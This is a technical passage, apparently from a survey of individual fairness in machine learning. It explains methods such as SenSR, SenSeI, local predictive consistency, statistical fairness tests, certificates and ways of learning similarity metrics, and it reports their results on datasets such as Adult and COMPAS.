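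Berk and colleagues define a "price of fairness" to compare the loss of accuracy across datasets. It is the lowest error achievable when the penalty must fall to a given share of its original value, divided by the error with no such limit. They calculated it for six datasets on income, crime rates, reoffending, credit default, bar exams and prison sentences. This ratio stayed low for reoffending and sentences but rose steadily for crime rates and bar exams. In most of the datasets, individual fairness reduced accuracy more than group fairness did. Giving each group its own weights barely improved the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

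A penalty of this type can follow a similarity metric if one replaces ω with a weight Wᵢⱼ that falls with the distance between two people's features, and includes pairs within groups:

½ × Σ Wᵢⱼ × (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))².

The graph Laplacian penalty, named after the matrix that expresses it, applies to any difference between the predictions for similar people, even one that the Lipschitz condition would allow.

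### Training against the worst comparable case

A penalty on pairs covers only people in the sample. Investigators of discrimination have long used a more active approach, the correspondence study, in which they alter an application and see whether the response changes. *SENSEI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) cites a well-known study in Boston and Chicago, in which fictitious résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names.

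Sensitive Subspace Robustness (SenSR), the method of *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, automates the search for such alterations and trains the predictor on what it finds. For a person with features x and outcome y, it looks for the features x′ that maximise

loss(f(x′), y) − κ × d(x, x′)².

The loss measures how badly the prediction for x′ fits the outcome y, and κ sets the penalty for moving away from x. The projector distance gives no penalty for movement within the sensitive subspace, so applicant A in the lending example, with income 1 and neighbourhood index 1, can move to (0.4, 0.2) without penalty. This lowers the lender's original score from 1.5 to 0.5. If A repaid the loan, a predictor based on that score has a higher loss at the new point, and training changes the weights to reduce that loss.

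The full objective is

minimise over f: the largest average loss over all populations P with W(P, sample) ≤ ε.

W is the least average squared distance over which one must move the people in the sample to obtain P, with their outcomes unchanged. The budget ε stops the search from turning people into others who are not comparable. The largest average loss looks impossible to calculate, but it equals the smallest value, over all prices κ ≥ 0, of

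κε + average over the sample of max over x′ of [loss(f(x′), y) − κ × d(x, x′)²].

Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a small batch of people from the sample.
2. Search for the worst comparable features x′ for each of them.
3. Raise κ if the average squared distance moved exceeds ε, and lower it if not.
4. Adjust the predictor to reduce its loss on the altered people.

This objective compares losses, whereas the Lipschitz condition compares predictions, so an inaccurate predictor fails the objective even if it treats everyone alike. The objective also limits an average, and Yurochkin and colleagues stress that it detects only aggregate violations.

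Yurochkin and Sun's later method, Sensitive Set Invariance (SenSeI), compares the predictions themselves. Its penalty is

R(f) = the largest average of D(f(x), f(x′)),

where x follows the population's distribution, the search chooses x′ for each x, and the average distance between them is at most ε. D measures the difference between two predictions. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus ρ × R(f), so a user can adjust ρ to trade accuracy against fairness. A constant predictor has R = 0 however inaccurate it is.

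A small R limits how many people can get a very different prediction from someone similar to them. At most a share R/t of people have someone within distance ε whose prediction differs from theirs by t or more. For example, if R is 0.02, at most 20% of people have someone within that distance whose prediction differs from theirs by 0.1 or more.

The results on the Adult income data show the benefits and drawbacks of these methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the predictor's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on low earners. The next two columns give the share of people whose classification stays the same when only the recorded trait changes. The last column gives the typical gap between men and women in how often the predictor correctly identifies high and low earners.

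| Method | Balanced accuracy | Same for husband and wife | Same for every gender and race | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% | 0.179 |
| Projection | 82.7% | 86.8% | 100% | 0.145 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 0.068 |
| SenSeI (ρ = 40) | 76.8% | 94.5% | 96.3% | 0.043 |

SenSR and SenSeI did much better than projection with "husband" and "wife", probably because their budget ε also covers small movements outside the sensitive subspace. On the word classifier described earlier, SenSR with directions learned from the long list of baby names left a gap of 0.3 between typically White and African-American names, compared with 1.0 for projection at the same accuracy.

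SenSeI's other tests used text. In one, a classifier flagged toxic comments, and Yurochkin and Sun swapped identity words such as "gay" and "straight". SenSeI raised the share of comments that kept their classification across all 50 identity words from 62% to 77%, but lowered balanced accuracy from 80.7% to 79.1%. SenSR reached 73%, but the results varied by 4 or 5 points between runs, so the difference between the two methods is uncertain. In another test, a classifier predicted people's occupations from short biographies. Swapping male and female pronouns left 97.7% of predictions unchanged, up from 94.2%, with no loss of accuracy.

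Both papers prove that the average unfairness in a sample approaches the average in the population as the sample grows. For SenSR, the bound includes a term for errors in the distance that more training data will not remove unless the distance also improves. For SenSeI, the bound is very loose. With distances and predictions that differ by at most 1 and ε = 0.1, one of its terms is 480/√n, so reducing that term to 0.1 takes about 23 million people. The guarantees also assume that the search finds the worst case. For a neural network, the search may miss it, and the measured unfairness will then be too low.

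### Local predictive consistency

Zhao and Ng go back to comparing people within a dataset, but they compare each prediction with an average of the neighbours' predictions. They first give every pair a weight:

Wᵢⱼ = exp(−γ × distance²) if the distance between i and j is at most τ, and 0 otherwise.

Each person is also their own neighbour, with weight 1. Dividing each row of W by its total gives the matrix P. In symbols, P = D⁻¹W, where the diagonal matrix D holds the row totals. If f is the list of everyone's predictions, then Pf is the list of their neighbourhood averages, and the penalty is

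Ω = (1/n) × Σ (f(xᵢ) − (Pf)ᵢ)².

This example uses the lender's four applicants with the original scores, the distance that ignores the sensitive direction, and τ = 0.5. γ is chosen so that a person at distance 0.5 has weight 0.5. A and B are at distance 0 from each other and 0.5 from D. C is 0.5 from D and 1 from A and B. A's neighbourhood average is (1.5 + 2.5 + 0.5 × 2.75) / 2.5 = 2.15.

| Applicant | Score | Neighbourhood average | Difference |
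|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 2.15 | −0.65 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.15 | +0.35 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| D | 2.75 | 2.30 | +0.45 |

The penalty is the average of the squared differences, about 0.20. Ben-David and colleagues objected that a violation of the Lipschitz condition does not show which of the two people was wronged. The differences here suggest it may be A, whose score is furthest below those of similar applicants.

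#### Forms for three kinds of prediction

For regression, training minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty, λΩ. Zhao and Ng predict the logarithm of salaries and medical charges, so the penalty limits proportional differences between the predicted amounts.

For yes-or-no classification, f(xᵢ) is a probability, and there are two ways to average the neighbours. The first method takes a weighted average of their probabilities. The second averages their log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and converts the result back to a probability. If two equally weighted neighbours have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99, the first method gives 0.745 and the second 0.91. The two methods usually performed about equally well in the experiments.

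Time-to-event prediction estimates how long it will be until something happens, such as a patient's death. Many records are incomplete because the study ended first. Zhao and Ng cover two types of model:

- A Cox model gives each person a risk at time t of h₀(t) × exp(f(x)), where h₀ is a baseline shared by everyone. The penalty applies to f, the logarithm of relative risk.
- Other models predict a survival curve, S(t), the probability that the event has not yet happened at time t. The method averages the neighbours' curves at each moment, and the penalty adds up the squared gap between a person's curve and that average over the whole follow-up period.

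#### Results on seven datasets

Zhao and Ng compared their penalty with the graph Laplacian penalty, using the same neural network and neighbours for both. The table shows selected settings. The bottom rows, which cover the medical and re-arrest data, use the Cox model. "Inconsistency" is the average absolute difference between a prediction and its neighbourhood average.

| Dataset | People | Predicted | Accuracy measure | Laplacian: accuracy | Laplacian: inconsistency | New penalty: accuracy | New penalty: inconsistency |
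|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 46,447 | high income | AUC | 0.875 | 0.001 | 0.877 | 0.012 |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | reoffending | AUC | 0.620 | 0.00001 | 0.661 | 0.002 |
| Employee Salary | 10,000 | salary | typical error | 10,749 | 0.017 | 5,586 | 0.034 |
| Insurance | 1,338 | medical charges | typical error | 11,978 | 0.069 | 8,468 | 0.292 |
| FLCHAIN | 7,874 | death | C-index | 0.921 | 0.018 | 0.922 | 0.034 |
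| WHAS | 481 | death | C-index | 0.561 | 0.161 | 0.662 | 0.308 |
| ROSSI | 432 | re-arrest | C-index | 0.599 | 0.016 | 0.700 | 0.038 |

The typical error is the root mean squared error, so lower is better. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs in which the model correctly ranks who has the event first, and random guessing gives 0.5. The new penalty was more accurate in every row but also left more inconsistency, so the table does not show a better trade-off. On Adult, the two methods can be compared at similar levels of inconsistency. The average difference between neighbours was about 0.23 for both, and the AUC was 0.877 for the new penalty and 0.873 for the Laplacian. Zhao and Ng do not claim that their method is better everywhere.

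The results for the two smallest datasets depend heavily on the data split. Over five random splits, the strongest penalty on the Cox model raised the average C-index for ROSSI from 0.56 to 0.64 but lowered it for WHAS from 0.67 to 0.54.

Zhao and Ng also tested the older methods on Adult. They counted the share of people whose prediction differs from the neighbourhood average by more than 0.005. SenSR had a balanced accuracy of 76.7%, but half of its predictions exceeded that limit. SenSeI reduced the share to 19% with a balanced accuracy of 71.0%, and the new penalty reduced it to 18% with 73.7%. The Laplacian nearly matched the new penalty, at 18% and 73.5%. This measure favours methods that train on neighbourhoods, and SenSR and SenSeI ran with default settings.

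A user most concerned about the worst-treated people can make the penalty more sensitive to large differences. In the salary data, a penalty on the average size of the differences left 7.6% of people more than 0.05 from their neighbourhood average. A penalty that approximates the largest difference reduced this to 1.3%, but raised the mean absolute error from 8,237 to 10,945.

#### What the neighbourhood average misses

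The penalty restricts bends in the predictions more than their steepness. Suppose five applicants are equally spaced in a row, each with only the adjacent applicants as neighbours, and scores rise by the same amount from each applicant to the next. Whether this amount is 0.1 or 10, the middle three match their neighbourhood averages exactly, and only the two at the ends differ from theirs. A Lipschitz condition would limit this amount.

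The experiments show a similar pattern. With the strongest penalty on Adult, average inconsistency fell by 81%, but the average difference between two neighbours' predictions fell by only 25%, from 0.26 to 0.20. On COMPAS, the reductions were 99.8% and 68%. Zhao and Ng rightly say that cancellation cannot explain the whole improvement, since the differences between neighbours' predictions also fell. But the inconsistency score greatly overstates how much closer the predictions for similar people became.

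The neighbourhoods were also wide. In the main experiments, τ was 5 and γ was 0.001, so every neighbour had a weight between 0.975 and 1, and the similarity-weighted average was nearly an unweighted one. Judging by the distances Zhao and Ng report for the training data, 5% to 10% of all pairs in Adult counted as neighbours, as did more than a quarter of pairs in the salary data.

Different scores also single out different individuals as cause for concern. Madeleine Waller and colleagues proposed a score that counts how many of a person's nearest neighbours receive the same final class as that person. Under the strongest penalty, average agreement with the five nearest neighbours rose from 89% to 95% in Adult and from 88% to 99% in COMPAS. But before any penalty, the correlation between the two scores' rankings of individuals was only 0.26 in Adult and about zero in COMPAS. One reason is that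 the final class can differ for nearly equal probabilities, such as 0.49 and 0.51, and be the same for very different ones, such as 0.55 and 0.99.

A person's score also depends on who else is in the dataset. Zhao and Ng trained with neighbours from the training data, then measured inconsistency among people the model had not seen. The results are evidence about similar populations and give no guarantee for a newcomer. A lender could compare each new applicant with a fixed reference population, but a different population could give a different result for the same prediction.

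### A statistical test for unfairness

*Statistical inference for individual fairness* turns the search for a worse-treated comparable person into a hypothesis test. Starting from each person in an audit sample, the auditor moves the features in small steps in the direction that most increases

loss(f(x′), y) − κ × d(x, x′)²,

and stops after a fixed number of steps. The auditor then divides the loss at the end by the loss at the start. A ratio of 1 means that the search found nothing worse.

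The predictor counts as fair if the average ratio in the population is at most 1.25. This threshold adapts the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the average ratio in a sample of n people is S and its standard deviation is V, the auditor rejects fairness when

S − 1.645 × V / √n > 1.25.

The number 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly rejecting a fair predictor to about 5% in large samples. Suppose S = 1.40 and V = 1.2. With 400 people, the left side is 1.30 and the auditor rejects fairness. With 100 people, it is 1.20 and the auditor does not reject fairness, even though the average ratio is the same. An unfair predictor may therefore pass because it was tested on too few people.

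The researchers tested each of four predictors ten times on the Adult dataset. They measured the gender gap as the average of the differences between men and women in true positive rate and false positive rate.

| Predictor | Balanced accuracy | Gender gap | Average test statistic | Rejected as unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.7% | 0.151 | 3.68 | 10 of 10 |
| Projection | 82.5% | 0.147 | 1.66 | 9 of 10 |
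| Method for group fairness | 80.0% | 0.001 | 5.71 | 10 of 10 |
| SenSR | 76.5% | 0.074 | 1.02 | 0 of 10 |

The group fairness method almost eliminated the gender gap but did worst on the individual fairness test. SenSR passed that test every time, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because SenSR trains against nearly the same search that the test uses.

The test supports a conclusion about the whole population if the sample is random and the auditor did not use it for training. But the conclusion is about the average ratio. If the ratio is 20 for 1% of people and 1 for everyone else, the average is 1.19 and the predictor counts as fair. The error guarantee covers only false accusations, which it limits however early the search stops. A short search can still miss violations, so the researchers recommend running it for as long as computing resources allow. They used 500 steps on the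 Adult dataset.

If the distance is slightly wrong, the paper's bound on the resulting error in the ratio grows exponentially with the length of the search. In a simulation where only one of two features should have mattered, the researchers rotated the ignored direction by 5 and then 10 degrees, and the test began to reject some predictors that put a large weight on the legitimate feature. The auditor needs access to the model's internal calculations to find the direction of each step, so the test suits a company's own staff better than a rejected applicant.

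### Certificates that cover every pair

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no pair of people violates a stated limit. For a linear score, the proof is a short calculation. The lender's projected score satisfies the Lipschitz condition with L = 0.5, so any two people within distance 0.2 get scores that differ by at most 0.1, whether or not they are in the data.

Benussi and colleagues calculate an upper limit on how much a neural network's predictions can differ for any two people within distance ε. Checking only a sample of people could miss places where the network is steep, because its slope varies. They enclose each curved function inside the network between straight-line pieces, then use a mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, to find the largest difference that this simplified network allows. The real network cannot exceed that difference.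 They also use the method during training to make networks fairer.

Suppose the rule allows a difference of 0.1. An upper limit of 0.08 proves that the network complies everywhere. With an upper limit of 0.15, the network may still comply, because the straight-line pieces may be too loose, so an auditor would have to find an actual pair that differs by more than 0.1 to show a violation. Finer pieces give a tighter limit but take more computing time, which also grows quickly with the size of the network.

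Unlike the statistical test, this proof does not depend on a random sample, so it still holds if the lender's customers change. It covers the range of features that the auditor specified. That range may include combinations that no real person has, such as being 20 years old with 30 years of work experience, and a network can fail because of them. The proof does not establish accuracy, and it establishes fairness only under the distance and the ε that the auditor chose.

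### Tolerances that change the verdict

Each of these tests needs a tolerance, and changing it can change the result. One such tolerance is the radius within which people count as similar. Zhao and Ng repeated their Adult experiment with radii from 4.7 to 6.8. Average inconsistency rose from 0.15 to 0.22, although balanced accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. In the salary data, widening the radius from 3.4 to 4.8 more than doubled inconsistency, from 0.08 to 0.18. A wider radius compares people who are less alike, so larger differences in their predictions are expected and may be justified.

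A predictor can look fair under a small radius because some people have no neighbours to be compared with. In the main experiments, a quarter of the WHAS test patients had no neighbour, and each received a perfect score. Zhao and Ng therefore report the share of people who have neighbours and calculate separate results for them.

An auditor must also choose how large a difference in predictions to accept. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* shows how this choice can distort comparisons between methods. It studies models that predict several outcomes at once, such as a patient's risk of death and length of stay. The audit draws random pairs of patients and outcomes and measures how far the difference between two scores exceeds a tolerance δ. Researchers often derive δ from distances inside the model being tested, so a model that spreads people further apart internally gets a larger tolerance, even if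 its predictions are no more consistent.

On one set of intensive-care records, the tolerances derived in this way ranged from 0.275 to 0.416 across four methods. A score difference of 0.35 exceeds the lowest tolerance by 0.075 but is within the highest. When the researchers gave seven methods the same tolerance on another set of hospital records, one method moved from last place to first, and another from sixth to third. The new order is also uncertain, because the top three methods had average excesses between 0.300 and 0.307 and the researchers ran each method only three times.

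This audit is a weak measure of individual fairness. The paper describes δ as a radius of similarity, but its formal definition uses δ to limit the difference between scores for randomly drawn pairs, without requiring the two patients to be similar. The audit may also compare one patient's risk of death with another's predicted length of stay. The problem with tolerances is separate, since any audit that lets each model set its own limit has it.

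The paper's remedy is to choose one tolerance from reference data before comparing methods, use it for all of them, and publish how it was chosen. The same precaution makes sense for the radius. Two auditors who follow this advice can still reach opposite verdicts on the same predictor if they choose different tolerances, and they cannot tell from the predictor or its accuracy which of them is right.

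## Where the distance comes from and who sets it

Dwork and colleagues expected someone other than the company using the predictor to choose the distance. A regulator might impose it, or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and it would be public and open to continual revision. Ideally it would reflect who is truly similar for the task or, where nobody knows that, the best approximation society can agree on. They pointed out that lenders and college admissions offices already used measures of similarity, such as credit scores, and argued for making these public.

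Dwork and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, admit that justifying access to a distance that measures how similar two people are for a given task is one of the hardest parts of their framework. They discuss AALIM, a project that helps cardiologists find earlier patients similar to a new one, but it did not yet supply the kind of distance they needed. Credit scores are easier to obtain, but Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, warn that these may encode past discrimination. Nine years after the original proposal, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, knew of no widely accepted fair distance for most prediction tasks.

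One shortcut is to count borrowers as similar if they are equally creditworthy. Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, object that this ties fairness to the quantity the lender is trying to predict. A college that measured similarity by expected grades could not use that distance to favour disadvantaged applicants whose expected grades are lower.

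### Comparators in discrimination law

Courts already decide who is comparable with whom. A US employee who alleges discrimination often points to a comparator, a "similarly situated" colleague outside the protected group whom the employer treated better. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court said that evidence that the employer had kept or rehired white workers who committed comparably serious acts against it would be especially relevant. In *Lewis v. City of Union City* (2019), a federal appeals court required comparators to be similar "in all material respects". Such a comparator ordinarily engaged in the same basic conduct as the plaintiff, under the same policy and supervisor, and had a similar work history.

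Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires "no material difference" between the circumstances of the cases being compared, but lets a claimant rely on a hypothetical comparator, which helps when no suitable colleague exists. The legal scholar Suzanne Goldberg, in *Discrimination by Comparison* (2011), criticises US courts for relying so heavily on comparators, partly because modern workplaces seldom contain a close enough match.

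A court compares a few people after the event and can explain in words which differences matter, whereas a similarity metric must assign a number to every possible pair in advance. Under the comparator test, a court may reject the comparison altogether if a colleague is slightly better qualified, but the Lipschitz condition still limits how much better the employer may treat that colleague.

No major anti-discrimination law in force appears to require a similarity metric. New York City, for example, requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of their automated hiring tools, but these audits compare selection rates between groups. A regulator who wanted a metric would have to create one, and few people could write down a matrix of weights. Estimating the distance from sensitive attributes or a causal model avoids some of this work, but someone still has to decide which differences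 to ignore. Researchers have therefore looked for questions about similarity that people can answer.

### Comparisons and a few exact distances

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, imagines a "human fairness arbiter" who knows the field, has no explicit biases, and can recognise similarity without being able to define it. The arbiter can judge how far apart a and b are, or whether a is closer to b or to c, which is called a triplet query. The method relies mainly on triplet queries because they are easier than distance questions, which are hard to answer consistently.

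Errors in the distance matter more in one direction than in the other. If the estimated distances are too small, a predictor that is fair under them is also fair under the true ones. If they are too large, they permit unfair differences. Ilvento therefore looks for an α-submetric, a distance that never exceeds the true one by α or more. One can build such a distance from a single reference person r:

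d_r(x, y) = |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|.

By the triangle inequality, this is never larger than d(x, y). The arbiter's answers supply the distances from r as follows.

1. Sort everyone by distance from r, using only triplet queries.
2. Ask for the exact distances of the nearest and farthest people in the list. If these differ by more than α, split the list in half and repeat the step for each half.
3. Once the difference is at most α, give everyone in that part of the list the distance of its nearest member.

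Sorting a thousand people takes roughly 10,000 triplet queries. For a fixed α, the number of exact distances needed grows only logarithmically with the number of people.

The result depends on who the reference person is. In the lending example, under the distance that ignores the sensitive direction, applicants A and C are both 0.5 from D but on opposite sides. With D as the reference, d_r puts A and C at distance 0, although their true distance is 1, so the lender would have to treat them alike without justification. With A as the reference, d_r gives the correct distance between every pair of the four applicants.

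Ilvento's remedy is to use several references and keep the largest distance any of them gives for each pair, which is still never too large. Random references work if enough people have many close neighbours. About 155 references give a 95% chance of covering everyone who has at least 4% of the population close by. Sorting a thousand people by distance from each reference would take about 1.5 million comparisons. Ilvento describes the guarantees as conservative and suggests that choosing references less randomly may be more efficient.

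Scoring newcomers requires the further assumption that a program can learn from people's features whether they are within certain distances of each reference person. The basic version also requires the arbiter to answer with perfect consistency. A relaxed version lets the arbiter answer "too close to call" and allows limited errors in the exact distances, but the resulting metric is less accurate.

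### Comparisons alone

*Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* does without exact distances and allows for mistakes in the comparisons. A doctor might judge, for instance, whether one chest X-ray is more like a second or a third in its evidence of pneumonia. The method assumes that the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of noisy comparisons:

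P(judge finds k closer to i than j is) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d(i, j)² − d(i, k)²))).

If j and k are equally far from i, both answers are equally likely. In the lending example, A is 0.5 from D and 1 from C, so a judge finds D closer to A with probability 68%. If C were 2 from A, the probability would be 98%.

The distance is a Mahalanobis distance with the matrix K = AAᵀ, where A has one column for each of the r directions that matter. This form is called low-rank because r is smaller than the number of features. With 20 features and r = 3, K has 57 free parameters to estimate, compared with 210 if it is unrestricted. Ilvento gives a reason to expect few directions. Someone comparing college applications cannot keep every detail in mind, and may be judging only a few qualities, such as talent and work ethic.

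To fit the model, one looks for the A that makes the observed answers most likely. This means minimising the average of

log(1 + exp(−y × (d(i, j)² − d(i, k)²))),

where y is 1 if the judge found k closer and −1 if the judge found j closer. Gradient descent does this by repeatedly moving A a small step in the direction that lowers the average fastest. Because the loss is not convex in A, it can fail from a bad starting point. The method therefore begins with a "spectral" stage, so called because it uses eigenvectors.

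1. For each person i, treat the other people as players in a tournament, in which j beats k if the judge finds j farther from i. A random walk that favours winners spends most time on the people farthest from i. The logarithm of the time spent on each person gives their squared distance from i, up to an unknown constant.
2. Put these estimates in a table and subtract the row and column averages, which removes the constants.
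3. Solve an eigenvector problem to find the r directions in feature space that best reproduce the table. These give the starting A.
4. Run gradient descent from there.

With n people and T steps of gradient descent, the estimate K̂ satisfies, with high probability,

‖K̂ − K‖ ≤ constant × (e^(−T) + 1/n).

The first term soon becomes negligible, but reducing the second requires many more answers from judges. The theorem assumes that judges answer a fixed share of all possible triplets, and the number of triplets grows with the cube of n. Halving the second term therefore takes twice as many people but eight times as many answers. The tests on simulated data used 120 people and half of all triplets, or about 840,000 answers. At five seconds each, those answers would take about 1,170 hours.

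#### Whether fairness carries over to the true metric

For each of 14 datasets, the researchers generated answers from the Bradley–Terry model itself instead of collecting them from human judges. They used one of the random three-direction metrics mentioned earlier as the true metric. Five of the datasets were real, but they supplied only the features and outcomes. The researchers estimated the metric from the answers, trained a neural network with SenSeI to be fair under the estimate, and measured its fairness under both the estimated and the true metric.

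The two measures are the loss ratio and the largest gap ratio. The loss ratio comes from the statistical test described earlier, and a value of 1 means that a search found no comparable people who were treated worse. The largest gap ratio is the highest value, across all pairs of people, of the difference between their predictions divided by the distance between them. It equals the smallest Lipschitz constant that holds for the data.

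| Dataset | Loss ratio, estimated metric | Loss ratio, true metric | Largest gap ratio, estimated metric | Largest gap ratio, true metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.000 | 0.998 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Credit card default | 0.998 | 1.003 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Diabetes | 1.001 | 1.000 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Community crime | 1.110 | 1.183 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Simulated, mildly correlated features | 0.999 | 1.002 | 13.6 | 26.1 |

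The loss ratios under the two metrics differed by less than 1% on every dataset except community crime, where they differed by 6.2%. The largest gap ratios differed much more. On credit card default, the ratio was 160% higher under the estimated metric, so the network was fairer than it appeared. On the simulated data in the last row, the network needed almost twice the Lipschitz constant that the estimated metric suggested. The true metric gave the higher ratio in 6 of the 14 datasets.

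The researchers prefer the loss ratio because a maximum can depend on one pair, and small errors in a short distance change that pair's gap ratio a lot. But the Lipschitz condition covers every pair, and it is strictest for people at short distances. Suppose the estimated metric ignores a direction 5 degrees away from the one it should ignore. Two people who differ by one unit along the direction it should ignore are then 0.09 apart instead of 0, and a predictor may treat them differently when the true metric requires equal treatment.

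The loss ratios are weak evidence of fairness. A search for higher losses should not lower them on average, yet several ratios are slightly below 1, so the search may have been ineffective. A constant predictor would have a ratio of exactly 1 under any metric, and the researchers report neither the networks' accuracy nor results for a network trained without the fairness penalty.

Triplet answers also don't determine how strict the condition is overall. In the Bradley–Terry model, larger distances produce more consistent answers, so judges who answer more consistently get larger distances, and so a looser metric, than hesitant judges who would rank every pair in the same order. A regulator would still have to choose the Lipschitz constant separately.

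### Comparable groups and labelled pairs

Sometimes people can name whole groups that ought to count as the same, as with the baby names in the word classifier. Mukherjee and colleagues turn this kind of evidence into a general method, FACE (Factor Analysis of Comparable Embeddings). It assumes that a person's features are a sum of three parts:

features = A × sensitive attributes + B × relevant attributes + noise.

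The features may be numbers a neural network produced from text or images. Within a group of comparable people, the relevant attributes hardly vary, so most of the variation should come from the sensitive attributes. FACE subtracts the group's average and then, as with the names, projects out the directions in which the group's members differ most.

The error in the resulting matrix is at most a bias b plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The bias is

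b = 1 / (s/t − 1),

where s is the variance that the sensitive attributes produce along their weakest direction, and t is the largest variance that everything else produces along any direction. If s is 11 times t, b is 0.1. If s is only twice t, b is 1 and the guarantee is empty, because the error between two such matrices can never exceed 1. A larger sample does not reduce b. If a lender's "comparable" applicants differ widely in savings, FACE may therefore treat savings as sensitive and ignore them.

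The alternative, EXPLORE, uses pairs that people have labelled as comparable or not. It assumes that

P(judge calls x and x′ comparable) = 2 / (1 + exp(d(x, x′)²)).

The probability is 100% at distance 0 and 54% at distance 1. EXPLORE chooses the Mahalanobis matrix that makes the labels most likely. This problem is concave in the matrix, so no special starting point is needed. Compared with FACE, EXPLORE gets less information from a large comparable group but is less affected by mixed groups and noisy labels. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend FACE where people can supply homogeneous groups and EXPLORE where there is less consensus. They report that training with the learned distances improved fairness on three tasks prone to gender or racial bias.

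### Enforcing fairness without the whole distance

A regulator may be able to limit unfairness without reconstructing the distance. Kim and colleagues would ask a panel, perhaps of social scientists, statisticians, demographers and ethicists, for the distances between a random sample of pairs. They assume nothing about the form of the distance, so the sample cannot reveal the distance between any other two people. They therefore relax the Lipschitz condition to one on averages. For every set S in a chosen collection of large sets of pairs, metric multifairness requires

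average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over S ≤ average of d(x, x′) over S + τ,

where τ is a small tolerance.

Their example is a steakhouse that wants to discourage customers from a certain group. If 10% of people are vegetarian, the owners can show their advert only to the group's vegetarians and to a random 10% of people outside the group. Both populations then see it equally often, so statistical parity holds. With a distance based only on whether people eat meat, and a set that pairs meat-eaters inside the group with meat-eaters outside it, the average distance is 0 but their chances of seeing the advert differ by 0.1. This violates the condition if τ is below 0.1.

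The number of distances the panel must supply is roughly

ln(|C| / ξ) / (γτ²),

where |C| is the number of sets, ξ the permitted probability of failure and γ the share of all pairs that the smallest set contains. With a million sets, ξ = 0.05, γ = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, this is about 170,000 distances, ignoring constants. A trillion sets would take less than twice as many. But these are exact distances, the kind of answer that Ilvento expects people to find hardest.

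An average can also hide unfair treatment. Suppose half the pairs in a set are at distance 0 but receive predictions 0.4 apart, while the other half are at distance 0.8 and receive equal predictions. The average gap between predictions is 0.2, which is below the average distance of 0.4, even though half the pairs violate the Lipschitz condition.

#### Reports of unfair decisions

Gillen and colleagues require only that the regulator "knows unfairness when he sees it". In each round, a lender sees k applicants, gives each a probability of receiving the one available loan, and draws the recipient at random. The lender then learns how profitable that loan was, and the regulator names every pair of applicants whose probabilities differed by more than the distance between them, without saying by how much. The lender knows neither the distance nor how profit depends on the features. They assume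 that the distance is a Mahalanobis distance and that expected profit is linear in the features.

Every report rules out some possible distances. To learn quickly, the lender should act as if the true distance were in the middle of those still possible, so that each violation eliminates a large share of them. To earn more, it should assume whichever remaining distance allows the most profit, but a violation may then eliminate very few. Gillen and colleagues' algorithm limits both problems. Compared with the best fair policy, the lender's total loss of profit over T rounds grows roughly with √T. With m features, the number of rounds with a violation larger than ε is at most about

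k² × m² × ln(m/ε),

ignoring constants. With 5 applicants per round, 10 features and ε = 0.01, that is about 17,000 rounds. A lender that makes millions of decisions might accept this, but a university with one admissions round a year could not.

The regulator doesn't have to state a distance, but must still see every applicant's probability of getting the loan and spot even tiny violations in every round. A court usually sees only who got the loan. The fairness condition also applies only within a round, so two identical applicants may have different chances in different rounds.

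#### Guessing the missing similarities

A third approach starts with a few known similarities and uses a model to add more. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to networks, such as authors linked by joint papers. The method first trains a neural network, penalizing different outputs for members known to be similar. A second model then predicts more similar pairs. The method adds the most probable ones, plus some random pairs to reach members it has no information about. In the main experiments, it repeated both steps 15 times.

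On the co-author network, the bias score, which adds up squared differences between similar members, fell from 32,624 to 2,780, and the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell from 0.92 to 0.78. Training only on the known similarities gave a bias score of 8,021 and an F1 score of 0.88.

Salganik and colleagues combine the two measures into one score, with a weight of 70% on the accuracy preserved and 30% on the bias removed. They report that FairExpand scored best on five of six networks. But their formula, applied to their reported averages, gives training only on the known similarities a higher score than FairExpand on three of the six, including the co-author network (0.90 against 0.87). The advantage of guessing is therefore uncertain.

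The similarities in these experiments came from a formula applied to the features, not from people. If people had judged similarity, the random additions would include pairs that nobody considers similar. By Ilvento's reasoning, treating the two people in such a pair alike does not make the predictor unfair under the true distance, but can make it less accurate.

### What human judges did

For *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed attention checks and took at least 45 minutes. The participants all assessed the same 200 defendants. For each one, they rated the likelihood of reoffending within two years on a five-point scale, decided whether to grant bail, and stated their confidence in that decision.

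The researchers inferred how similar two defendants were from their risk ratings instead of asking participants to compare them directly, so a defendant rated 2 was closer to one rated 3 than to one rated 5. They chose this design because organisations often already have records of judgements of individuals, whereas comparisons have to be collected specially. Participants gained 10 cents for each bail decision that matched the defendant's later record and lost 10 cents for each that did not. The learned distance therefore describes perceived risk, which may differ from what the participants would have considered fair.

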